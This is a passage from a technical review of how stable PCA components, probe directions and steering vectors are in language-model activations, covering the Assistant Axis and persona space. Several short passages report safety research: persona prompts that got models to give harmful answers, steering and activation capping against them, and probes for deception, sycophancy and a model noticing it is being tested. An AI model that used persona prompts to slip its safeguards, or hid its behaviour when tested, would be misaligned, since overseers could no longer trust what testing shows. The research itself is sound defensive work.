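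Even a moderate rotation can change the name an analyst would choose for a component. Lu and colleagues ran the same responses through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and compared the components directly, since the two models share coordinates. They call the components nearly identical, but the cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 correspond to angles of 22, 30 and 34 degrees. For each of the three components, they list the five roles at either end, and only three of these ten roles are the same in both models.

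For PC3, one list has archaeologists, collectors and composers at one end and teachers and teenagers at the other, a contrast that Lu and colleagues tentatively call "solitary" to "relational". The other list has philosophers, simulacra and viruses at one end and mechanics, procrastinators and fools at the other, and a reader would be unlikely to choose the same name for it. Names should therefore be based on the loadings of all the roles, not just the ten most extreme.

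The components differed even though each role's vectors in the two models had cosines above 0.99. Lu and colleagues probably computed these cosines before subtracting the mean. If so, the cosines mostly reflect the large average that all roles share, which PCA removes.

### Rotation or a real difference?

If the components of two models disagree, the models may have the same subspace with different axes, or they may represent different things. In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) encountered the first possibility, well before the recent work on personas. They trained small networks to solve Poisson's equation on a square and looked for components of the first layer with a method equivalent to PCA when it compares a layer with itself. Repeated analyses of the same networks gave slightly different components,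 although the correlation values that ranked them hardly changed. Many of these values were almost equal, and some components came in pairs that the method could not reliably separate. In one network, the first two components contained the same information as the coordinates x and y, but along rotated axes.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) measured such a rotation. They trained two groups of 30 networks in the same way, on images with random labels, and computed the covariance of the first-layer weights in each group. The fifth and sixth eigenvalues were 0.107 and 0.104. Each of the two eigenvectors from one group was a mixture of both eigenvectors from the other, with weights of 0.86 and 0.36, a rotation of about 23 degrees. About 87% of each vector's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the other group's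 two eigenvectors, so the plane was more stable than the individual eigenvectors.

For the persona components, the published correlations rule out the simplest kind of rotation. If Qwen and Llama had the same PC2–PC3 plane and differed only by a rotation θ of the axes, both correlations would be cos θ, but they are 0.89 and 0.56.

A rotation among the first three components can't explain the difference either. If the loadings on different components of one model are uncorrelated, which should be roughly true, the squared correlations of any component with all the components of the other model add up to at most 1. Llama's PC3 has a squared correlation of 0.31 with Qwen's PC3. Its squared correlation with Qwen's PC2 is at most 1 − 0.89² = 0.21, because Llama's PC2 already accounts for the rest, and with Qwen's PC1 it is at most 1 − 0.92² = 0.15. The total is at most 0.68, so about a third or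 more of the variation in Llama's PC3 lies outside Qwen's first three components.

That third could still lie in Qwen's fourth or fifth component. To find out, one would measure the overlap between the two subspaces spanned by the same roles' loadings on each model's top k components, for a range of k. If the overlap rises to nearly 1 at a small k with a clear gap after it, the models share a subspace and only the axes differ. If it stays well below 1, the models differ in what they represent, or the estimates are too noisy.

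Splitting the data within each model would distinguish these last two cases. One could compute every role vector twice, using a different 120 questions each time, and compare the resulting components. If Llama's PC3 correlates at only 0.6 between the halves, its correlation of 0.56 with Qwen is no evidence of a real difference between the models. A correlation of 0.95 between the halves would mean that noise in the responses can't fully explain the difference. Lu and colleagues don't report such a test.

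For more than two models, one could use the stability index in *Globally aligned Principal Component Analysis for multi-group data* (2026). The index is 0 when all groups have the same subspace and 1 when every pair of subspaces is perpendicular.

Overlap far above chance doesn't by itself show that models or datasets share something specific to personas. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), four-dimensional persona subspaces from different domains overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones, but subspaces for writing style overlapped even more. The study therefore compared the shared persona subspace with the shared style subspace and found that 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

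### Why Lu and colleagues recommend a contrast vector

The abstract of *The Assistant Axis* gives that name to the leading component of persona space, but the paper then defines the axis differently, as

a = (mean default activation) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

Lu and colleagues recommend this contrast vector because PC1 may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three main models, the default activation did not fall at one end of PC1, and steering with PC1 gave ambiguous results. The contrast vector also doesn't require an eigengap, because it is the difference between two averages.

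At the middle layer, the contrast vector's cosine with PC1 is above 0.71 in all three models. This is very high for vectors with thousands of coordinates, but the angle could still be almost 45 degrees, with up to about half of the contrast vector's squared length perpendicular to PC1. Some of that perpendicular part is presumably a difference between the default Assistant and all the roles alike. PCA on the role vectors can't find this difference because it doesn't vary among them.

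The contrast vector is easy to reproduce. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed it for Qwen3-32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. The vectors from two independent runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and the vector from this subset had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

Their main experiment shows how such a repeat helps to identify a real difference. With prompts in 30 other languages, the cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. If the noise in the runs is independent, two noisy estimates of one shared axis should have a cosine of about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. The observed cosine is far lower, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. Translation errors might explain some of it, since no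 native speakers checked the machine-translated prompts.

Steering tests show that the axis affects behaviour in the way its name suggests. Lu and colleagues used prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona willing to give harmful answers, which succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses. Steering away from it made the models more willing to claim a human past or an invented name. They also tried activation capping, which changes an activation h only when its component along the axis v is below a threshold τ:

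h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With the contrast vector, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' benchmark scores.

However, these tests do not distinguish well between nearby directions. Steering with PC1 had similar effects to steering with the contrast vector, despite the angle between them. Capping distinguished them better, since PC1 was less effective than the contrast vector at reducing harmful responses in both models tested. Yoo and colleagues compared steering along each language's own axis with steering along the English axis in nine languages, including Swahili. When they steered away from the Assistant, the rate of harmful assistance was 2.1 percentage points higher with the language's own axis. The difference was statistically significant, but small for axes that point in such different directions.

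Testing a whole subspace avoids having to choose a single direction. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. To test whether the principal components they plotted were meaningful, they kept the first k components of a layer, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. This is evidence that the subspace is meaningful, but it doesn't show that the individual components are, because rotating the axes within the subspace would give exactly the same result.

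Kitouni and colleagues also checked for "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA can produce from smooth data that contain no oscillation. These waves have a different frequency in each component, and the slower ones explain more variance. The embeddings of proton numbers instead showed a split between even and odd numbers and a repeating pattern, which noise would not be expected to produce. In three dimensions, the numbers formed a helix. When the researchers fitted a helix to these points and changed its length and radius, the predicted binding energies changed in ways that resembled terms in a standard physical formula. A helix keeps its shape when the axes rotate, so interpreting the helix is safer than naming each component, as long as there is a clear gap in explained variance between the third and fourth components.

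### Tokens and averages

PCA over individual tokens and PCA over averaged vectors answer different questions. If every role contributes the same number of tokens, the covariance over all tokens is

Σ(tokens) = Σ(between role averages) + Σ(within roles)

PCA over tokens uses the sum of the between-role and within-role covariance, while PCA over role averages uses the between-role covariance plus a little noise from the within-role covariance. A direction that separates the roles well can therefore be the first component of the averages but a minor one among tokens, where topic and grammar vary much more. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components found by Lu and colleagues accounted for only 19% to 34% of the activation variance. So "the main axis of persona variation" does not mean the main axis of variation in the model's activations.

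Token analyses also have much larger samples than the few hundred averages, but a few extreme tokens can dominate them.

### Extreme activations

Suppose that a fraction q of the tokens is displaced by the same vector, of length R. This adds a variance of

q(1 − q)R²

along that vector. If q is 0.8%, R has to be only about 11 times the typical spread of the other tokens for this one direction to hold half of the total variance. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 99.7% of the variance. When they removed the 0.8% of tokens with a norm more than five times the median, its share fell to 2.9%. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result.

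Choices that analysts rarely think of as part of PCA can have effects just as large. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1 held 77% of the variance with the usual start-of-text marker and 9% without it. In Pythia-160M, its share fell from 88% to 67% to 33% as text length increased from 128 to 512 to about 2,000 tokens, probably because the extreme tokens became rarer. The share also depended on the layer, rising from 5% in the embeddings to 93% a few layers later and dropping to 6% after the final normalisation. It stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout untrained copies of the same model, so training creates the dominant direction. Image models can also have a dominant direction. PC1 held 96% of the variance of the image patches in DINOv2, but only 4% in a version trained with extra tokens that can take over this role.

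The problem is less severe in some models and set-ups. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest activation dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 40 in Llama-3-8B. Models like Qwen2.5-1.5B needed only one or two components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in their middle layers, while models like Llama-3-8B needed hundreds. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) often leaves out the first position because it can hide structure among the other tokens. That works for GPT-2, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B, but not for the Pythia models, which also have extreme activations at other positions.

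Leaving out extreme tokens or dimensions is reasonable when studying the others, but calling them noise would be wrong. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that masking any one of a few dimensions sharply reduces a model's accuracy, and that other dimensions are active for particular subjects such as biology.

Persona vectors avoid most of this problem. The average covers only response tokens, so it excludes the first position of the text. Extreme activations that occur equally often in every role add the same amount to each average, and centring removes that amount. Extreme activations could still affect a component if the tokens that trigger them, perhaps certain punctuation marks, were more common in some roles than in others.

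### Centring and scaling

Without centring, PCA finds the eigenvectors of Σ + μμᵀ, where μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance. If μ is large compared with the spread around it, the first eigenvector points almost exactly along μ and describes what all the inputs have in common.

The point that the analyst subtracts also matters. Subtracting the default Assistant activation from the role vectors, instead of their own mean, would give

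Σ + ccᵀ

where c is the difference between the default activation and the mean role vector. This is almost the same as the contrast vector, so PC1 would turn towards it. Centring on the roles answers how they differ from one another, while centring on the Assistant also includes how they differ from it.

Standardisation centres the data and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. PC1 of the centred data lies 3 degrees from the first coordinate's axis. After standardisation it lies at 45 degrees, as it would for any positive correlation. The eigenvalues of the standardised data are 1 plus and minus the correlation, so a correlation of 0.01 leaves a gap of only 0.02 between them. Standardisation can therefore reduce the influence of a few very large coordinates while making the remaining eigenvectors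 less stable. Lu and colleagues call their role vectors "standardized", but they only subtracted the mean.

### The choice of prompts

The variance formula q(1 − q)R² also applies to a list of roles, so whoever writes the list partly decides the order of the components. If half of the roles are fantastical and differ from the rest by a vector of length R, they add 0.25R² along that direction. If only 5% are fantastical, they add 0.05R², about a fifth as much, and another contrast might become PC1.

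The filter that Lu and colleagues applied to responses may have had a similar effect. Since 275 roles gave 448 vectors for Gemma, at least 173 roles appear twice, once with the model fully in character and once with it still calling itself an AI. The minimum is 188 for Qwen and 102 for Llama. These pairs build a contrast between role-playing and the Assistant into the data, which could strengthen PC1 or turn it towards that contrast. Running PCA on the fully role-playing vectors alone would show how much the pairs matter. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the trait analysis has no such pairs and its PC1 still separates traits one would expect of an assistant, such as calm and conscientious, from flippant and bitter ones.

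Other lists of personas have produced different first components. The personas in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) include ones that refuse, are frustrated, write in capitals or use emoji. Their PC1 runs from refusal to frustration, and their PC3 from emoji to capitals. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) applies the centring and PCA of Lu and colleagues to personas chosen for deception and sycophancy, and uses PC1 or the first three components as coordinates for detecting these behaviours. PC1 from such a list need not resemble the Assistant Axis, even in the same model.

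Repeatedly resampling the roles and recomputing the components would show how much the result depends on which roles are on the list. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), a study of a weather model, resamples its own data 1,000 times in this way. It then reports the cosine between each original component and the average of the resampled ones, which can hide instability. If every resampled vector lay 45 degrees from the original but in a different direction, the deviations would cancel in the average and the cosine would be close to 1. Averaging the individual cosines, after aligning the signs, would give 0.71.

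## When is the subspace found by a probe reliable?

A researcher with labelled data can find a direction for a concept without computing eigenvectors. The simplest such direction is the difference between two class means, which can stay nearly the same on a new sample of similar text. The weights of a trained classifier vary more from sample to sample, even when its accuracy is close to perfect. Rewording the prompts can change both directions a great deal.

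### Four ways to turn labels into a direction

Suppose some inputs have a property, such as being true, and others lack it. Let m = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, and let W be the within-class covariance.

The vector m itself involves no eigengap. With n₁ and n₀ independent inputs in the two classes, the expected squared length of its sampling error is about

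tr(W)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

where tr(W) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Dividing by ‖m‖² gives roughly the squared tangent of the angle between the estimated and true directions. If the spread within the classes, √tr(W), is five times the distance between their means, 100 inputs per class give an angle of about 35 degrees and 1,000 give about 13.

Linear discriminant analysis uses W⁻¹m, the direction along which the class means are furthest apart relative to the spread within the classes. Equal eigenvalues of W are harmless here, because rotating their eigenvectors leaves W⁻¹ unchanged. The smallest ones cause trouble, as in a least-squares probe, because W⁻¹ magnifies their errors. If there are fewer inputs than coordinates, the estimated W has no inverse at all. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore study the family

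(W + λI)⁻¹m

which approaches the direction of m as λ grows. An error E in W changes this inverse by at most ‖E‖/λ², so a larger λ gives a more stable direction but makes less use of what W reveals about the noise. (With more than two classes, discriminant analysis returns several directions from an eigenvalue problem, and these can be near-degenerate.)

Logistic regression has no eigengap either. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, its weights approach the discriminant direction as data accumulate. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, a linear boundary can usually separate the classes perfectly. In that case, as the penalty on large weights shrinks, the weights approach those of the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest to it.

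Of the four common methods, only PCA on paired differences needs an eigengap when there are two classes.

### PCA against the difference of means

Suppose that the difference d within each pair is m plus noise with covariance S. The average of ddᵀ is then

mmᵀ + S

Centring would remove the first term, so *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a random sign. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, has an option that instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. The resulting vectors, d/2 and −d/2, have the same principal components as the randomly signed differences would have if the signs were exactly balanced.

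Even then, the first component (PC1) need not point along m. Suppose m has length 3, and the noise has variance 10 along a direction u perpendicular to m and variance 1 in every other direction. The eigenvalues along m and u are then both 10 (9 + 1 for m), so PC1 could lie anywhere in the plane containing m and u, while the average of 100 differences typically tilts towards u by only about 6 degrees. If the variance along u were 15, PC1 would be u. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the general point that the direction of greatest variance among the differences need not be the one that turns negative examples into positive ones.

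The two methods can disagree widely in practice. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared m with the first principal component of the activations, using 50 prompt pairs for each of five traits in two models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Ignoring sign, which is arbitrary for a principal component, the two lines were 57 to 85 degrees apart. Yet classifiers gave similar scores to text steered with either vector, and Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behaviour cannot identify a unique direction.

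Their evidence that such vectors are equivalent is weaker than it looks, because insensitive classifiers would also give similar scores. In another test, they added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. This changed most classifier scores very little, even though it changed the model's raw scores for the next token by 54% to 105% as much as steering itself had.

### The Spectral Identifiability Principle

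Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a test of probe reliability that does use an eigengap. It starts from the matrix

Γ = E[hhᵀ]

the average of hhᵀ over inputs, without centring. Huang calls it the Fisher operator, though it is not the classical Fisher information. The probe classifies inputs using only their coordinates in the space spanned by Γ's top k eigenvectors. If Γ̂ is the estimate of Γ from n inputs and Δ = ‖Γ̂ − Γ‖, the Spectral Identifiability Principle says that the probe is stable when

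Δ < λₖ − λₖ₊₁

The argument has two steps. The sin Θ theorem first limits the angle θ between the true and estimated eigenspaces, which Huang states as sin θ ≤ Δ/gap. If no activation is longer than B, a tilt of θ then changes the probe's score by at most (1 + √2)B sin θ. Only inputs whose score was already that close to zero can switch class. Huang assumes that at most a fraction Ctᵏ of inputs have a score within t of zero, where the exponent κ (written here as k) is a property of the data and not the number of eigenvectors. The share of inputs that switch is then at most

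C[(1 + √2)BΔ/gap]ᵏ

With an exponent of 1, halving this bound requires halving Δ, which takes about four times as many inputs. The second step also requires the estimated axes to line up with the true ones, because the probe's coefficients belong to particular axes. Refitting the coefficients in the estimated subspace avoids this requirement.

Huang tested the principle on artificial data from Gaussian and heavy-tailed Student-t mixtures, with n from 100 to 1,000. The sine of the angle was below Δ/gap in every case, and the error rate changed sharply at around 500 inputs. That number depends on the chosen distributions, so it is not a rule for real neural network activations, which none of the experiments used. Clipping extreme values made little difference for Gaussian data but helped with heavy tails. The best cutoff there was at about the 51st to 53rd percentile, yet Huang's practical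 guide recommends searching only from the 80th to the 98th percentile.

Requiring Δ to be smaller than the gap is too weak by a factor of 2 to guarantee a stable subspace. Suppose Γ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and the estimate is diagonal with entries 1.4 and 1.6. Then Δ = 0.6 is smaller than the gap of 1, but the top eigenvector has turned by 90 degrees. Requiring Δ to be less than half the gap rules this out. This stricter condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a larger error leaves the subspace unchanged if it doesn't couple the top k eigenvectors to the others and the top k eigenvalues stay above the rest. The condition is irrelevant to a probe trained on the full activations, because that probe never uses the top eigenspace.

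A more serious limitation is that Γ contains no labels. With two classes of equal size and overall mean μ,

Γ = W + μμᵀ + ¼mmᵀ

The difference between the classes affects only the last term, which may be tiny compared with W. Centring removes only μμᵀ, which is the same for both classes, so it keeps the information about the labels, contrary to Huang's argument.

A probe can find a stable eigenvector that is unrelated to the label, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the first coordinate has variance 100 and no relation to the label, and the second is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus noise with variance 0.09. Then Γ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1.09. With 1,000 Gaussian inputs, Δ is typically about 4.5, far below the gap of 98.9, and the top eigenvector is typically within 0.2 degrees of the first axis. But a probe that uses this eigenvector is right only half the time,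 whereas the second coordinate alone is enough to classify more than 99.9% of inputs correctly.

On the same data, the difference of means is typically about 18 degrees from the second axis and classifies only about 62% of examples correctly, because the first coordinate varies so much that even a modest weight on it swamps the signal. Discriminant analysis gives that coordinate almost no weight and classifies nearly all of them correctly.

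Huang's procedure is still useful for checking a PCA subspace. It estimates Δ by splitting the data in two, computing Γ̂ on each half, and taking half the norm of the difference, which is about as large as the error of the full estimate. A researcher using that subspace for a probe also has to check, on separate inputs, that it predicts the label.

### Why accurate probes can have different weights

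If two coordinates carry nearly the same information, a probe can use either one or their average with equal accuracy. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but they give the same predictions. In thousands of correlated dimensions there are many such choices, and the sample, the penalty and the training procedure determine which one the probe learns.

A probe can also put weight on a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the first coordinate is the signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. The classes differ only along (1, 0), so a reader interpreting the weights could wrongly conclude that the second coordinate represents the concept.

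Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured both effects in 150 probes on two language models. The probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer if copied into a prompt that asks only for the answer. To recover the direction along which the classes differ, they multiplied each weight vector by the activation covariance. The result nearly matched the difference of means (median cosine 0.99). The median cosine between the weights and this direction was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

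They also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. For the least similar pair of the five, the median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference of means. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so these numbers overstate how closely probes trained on independent samples would agree. If errors from different questions are independent, weights trained on separate questions would have a cosine of about 0.3, compared with 0.96 for the difference of means. These estimates are rough, and the one for the weights is probably too low because it starts from the least similar pair.

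Small samples make high accuracy even less informative. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral categories on 64 examples each, in 2,048 dimensions, where a linear probe can normally fit any labelling of 64 examples. The probes were nearly perfect on test sentences too, but when Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs, the new directions in the early layers had average cosines of only 0.74 to 0.80 with the originals (angles of 37 to 42 degrees). The averages rose above 0.80 in later layers. Each resample contains about 63% of the original pairs, so fresh pairs would probably give lower agreement. The average cosine between categories also depended on the method, at about 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences of means.

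Probes on some puzzle-solving networks can also be accurate without having a stable direction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the directions of probes for the same property of a Sudoku position had cosines of about 0.71 across seeds. For mazes, several probes reached 78% to 85% accuracy with unstable directions, and even the directions the study counts as stable had cosines of only 0.47 to 0.79.

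Plain cosines can exaggerate such disagreements, because two probes may differ mainly in directions where activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) instead weights the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores. In one study, the activations had 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 100. A probe's weighted cosine with a reference probe from another domain explained 98% of the variation in how well the probe worked in that domain, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) found the same pattern in more models and concepts, and explained it mathematically for balanced classes with Gaussian scores.

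The weighted cosine is the better measure for researchers who only want to read a property from similar data. It is less suitable for comparing steering vectors, since steering can push activations in directions where they normally hardly vary. Sadeghi and Becker's experiments show that a direction that reads a concept better than m can steer less well. Across three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for m. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of m's steering effect when both caused the same disruption on neutral text. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as m.

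### Changing the prompts

A difference of means can be nearly identical across samples and still depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Noël paired each of six evaluation framings with each of six ordinary-use framings, keeping the task text the same, to produce 36 contrasts. Across ten models, directions from the same contrast on separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different contrasts had an average of 0.37.

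That 0.37 includes contrasts that share one of their two wordings. Noël also reports that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all contrasts, 40% is specific to the evaluation wording, and 32% is specific to the ordinary wording. These percentages imply a cosine of about 0.27, or an angle of 74 degrees, for contrasts that share no wording.

The agreement between halves is near-perfect partly because both sides of a contrast contain the same task, so most of what is specific to the task cancels. A single task is therefore enough to recover the direction with a cosine of 0.99, and adding more tasks can't reveal how the direction depends on wording. This dependence can also change a study's conclusion. Among four models of different sizes, the correlation between size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 across the 36 contrasts.

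Training prompts with different wording can produce steering vectors that perform similarly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors from several types of training prompt and found similar average effects on each dataset, though with every type, 29% to 43% of test examples moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that seven prompt types gave vectors with different directions, but their performance was correlated across datasets.

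A reproducible steering vector can still fail on many individual examples. If the differences for separate pairs have an average cosine of only 0.1 with one another, the mean of 250 differences is within about 11 degrees of the direction it would have with unlimited data. A typical single difference, however, is about 72 degrees from that direction. The 2025 study found that the average cosine among training pairs helped predict how well steering worked, so it provides information beyond the stability of the mean.

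### Concepts with more than one dimension

Two classes are not enough to show how many dimensions a concept has. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that a single direction separated 400 reasoning and recall examples as accurately as a 1,024-dimensional probe. But any linear probe for two classes reads out a single direction, its weight vector. Once a researcher projects out the difference between the class means, the means coincide, so no linear probe trained on those examples with cross-entropy can do better than a constant guess. Finding a larger subspace requires more classes or graded labels.

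Researchers have to choose the dimension of the subspace. *H-Probes* (2026) looks for positions in a tree and uses five dimensions for the distances between them. The resulting subspaces were highly similar across training sets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) chooses the dimension that best predicts correct answers on held-out data. This is reasonable for prediction, but if any dimension from three to six works almost equally well, a new sample may lead to a different choice.

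A researcher can check the chosen subspace by resampling. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering between languages, uses a score of 1 minus the average sine of the principal angles between the original and resampled subspaces. This score is stricter than the overlap. If every angle is 30 degrees, the score is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.75, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* finds subspaces without labels. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation from a few active units, each with its own direction. The subspace-aware version replaces single directions with groups of directions, usually six per group in the GPT-2 experiments, and adds a penalty that lowers a group's rank when it needs fewer dimensions. On artificial data, groups that matched a one-dimensional feature had an effective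 rank of 4.2 with this penalty and 7.1 without it. A group's rank can therefore greatly overstate the dimension of the concept it matches.

The paper's guarantee for estimating a subspace assumes activations spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t inside a k-dimensional subspace, with no noise. The second-moment matrix then has k eigenvalues equal to t²/k, and the rest are zero. The subspace has a clear eigengap, but its axes are completely arbitrary. The paper's Davis–Kahan argument gives a sufficient sample size of

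n ≥ 128 k² log(2D/p) t²/ε²

where D is the number of activation coordinates, ε is the largest allowed distance between an activation and the estimated subspace, and p is the probability of failure. For a plane in 4,096 dimensions, with ε = 0.1t and p = 0.05, this is about 615,000 activations. But without noise, any two activations that don't lie on the same line determine the plane exactly. The bound is correct but far too loose to guide data collection, and it does not cover the noise and overlapping features that make real subspaces hard to estimate.

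The paper's intervention tests are more informative about real models. In Mistral-7B, removing the part of an activation that lies in the subspace of the selected month group lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the subspaces of control groups left it at 84.7% or higher. For weekdays, the same intervention lowered the probability from 90.0% to 45.2%.

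## Can a stable direction still mislead?

A direction can come out the same in every sample and still mislead, because stability only shows that the procedure gives consistent results. PCA turns slow drift into waves, makes its components perpendicular, and ranks them by variance in whatever units the coordinates have, effects that can all be reproducible. Conversely, a direction that changes from sample to sample can still matter to the network's computation.

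### Waves from data that do not oscillate

Suppose a point takes n random steps of length 1 in a space with far more than n dimensions. Random steps in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of the positions after s and t steps is about the number of steps they share:

xₛ · xₜ ≈ min(s, t)

This table of inner products is the same for every such walk. After centring, its eigenvectors give the scores of the positions on the principal components. They are easier to find from the table's inverse, which has 2 on the diagonal and −1 beside it, apart from one corner entry. Multiplying a wave cos(ωt) by this inverse gives

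2cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t − 1)) − cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos ω) cos(ωt)

so the wave is an eigenvector. The two ends of the walk restrict the frequencies to about ω = πk/n, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and component k then holds a share of the variance of about

6/(π²k²)

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the principal components of a high-dimensional random walk and confirmed the results on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The first three components hold about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Over time, the walk's projection onto PC1 follows half a cosine wave, and its projection onto PC2 follows a whole one. Because cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1, a plot of PC2 against PC1 is a parabola. An analyst might mistake the curve for evidence of a process that changes course halfway, although every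 step is independent of the one before.

The random walk's principal components would easily pass a stability check. The first eigenvalue is four times the second, which is more than twice the third. Running PCA separately on the odd and even steps would give almost the same directions, because neighbouring positions differ by only one step. A second random walk would give the same curves, but along directions nearly perpendicular to those of the first.

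Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then ran PCA on the parameters of two models during training. For a ResNet-50 image classifier, the plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that PC1 held more of the variance, as it would if the walk also drifted steadily in one direction. A linear classifier behaved more like a random walk with a constant pull towards a centre. A parabola in such a plot is therefore weak evidence about the loss or the stages of training, because a random walk produces one too, even though training itself is not random, since the loss falls.

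In 2023, Shinn called such waves "phantom oscillations". In their commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that the waves arise in neuroscience when signals are smooth or shifted in time. Suppose each recording contains a single bump at a random time. The signal's values at two times vary together if the times are close enough to fall within the same bump, so their covariance depends mainly on the interval between them. The eigenvectors are then waves, as with the months of the year. Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar components.

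The length of the recording can determine the wavelength of the leading component. *Empirical Orthogonal Functions* (Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues, 2009), a review of PCA in climate science, describes measurements along a line in which each point depends only on its neighbour and on noise. The leading component is the longest wave that fits on the line, however strongly neighbouring points are related. Activations that change slowly along a text could produce the same pattern.

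Such curves can still accompany real stages of development. Some researchers have noticed that, in some cases, PC1 tracks a network's progress and PC2 turns near the middle of a real change, even if that is far from halfway through training, but the evidence is still informal. One way to test this is to analyse a different stretch of training. In a random walk with equal steps, the turn always falls halfway through the stretch, whereas a turn caused by a real change should stay near the same checkpoint. An off-centre turn does not by itself show a real change, because steps that shrink over time also move the turn towards the start. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the full training runs of their models resembled a random walk with shrinking steps.

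### Causes that are not perpendicular

Principal components are always perpendicular, but the causes of variation in a network need not be. Suppose a text's formality a and its technical detail b vary independently, each with variance 1, and shift the activations along unit vectors c₁ and c₂ that are 60 degrees apart:

h = a c₁ + b c₂

The covariance is then

Σ = c₁c₁ᵀ + c₂c₂ᵀ

with eigenvalues 1 + cos 60° = 1.5 and 1 − cos 60° = 0.5. PC1 lies halfway between the two causes, 30 degrees from each, and PC2 is 60 degrees from each. The eigengap is large, so 1,000 independent Gaussian inputs would determine these directions to within about 2 degrees. More data would only make the researcher more certain of two directions that match neither cause.

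Scores on PC1 are proportional to a + b, and scores on PC2 to b − a. An analyst who read the texts with the highest and lowest PC1 scores would find formal technical texts at one end and casual non-technical ones at the other, and might call the component "seriousness". That label would describe the texts fairly, but steering along PC1 would change formality and technical detail together.

Monahan and colleagues give an example with the same geometry, in which air pressure varies independently over the Atlantic and the Pacific, and the Arctic value is minus the sum of the two. The leading component explains 75% of the variance and combines all three regions into one hemispheric pattern, even though the two oceans are unrelated. They assume throughout their review that the covariance is known exactly, so none of their examples depend on sampling error.

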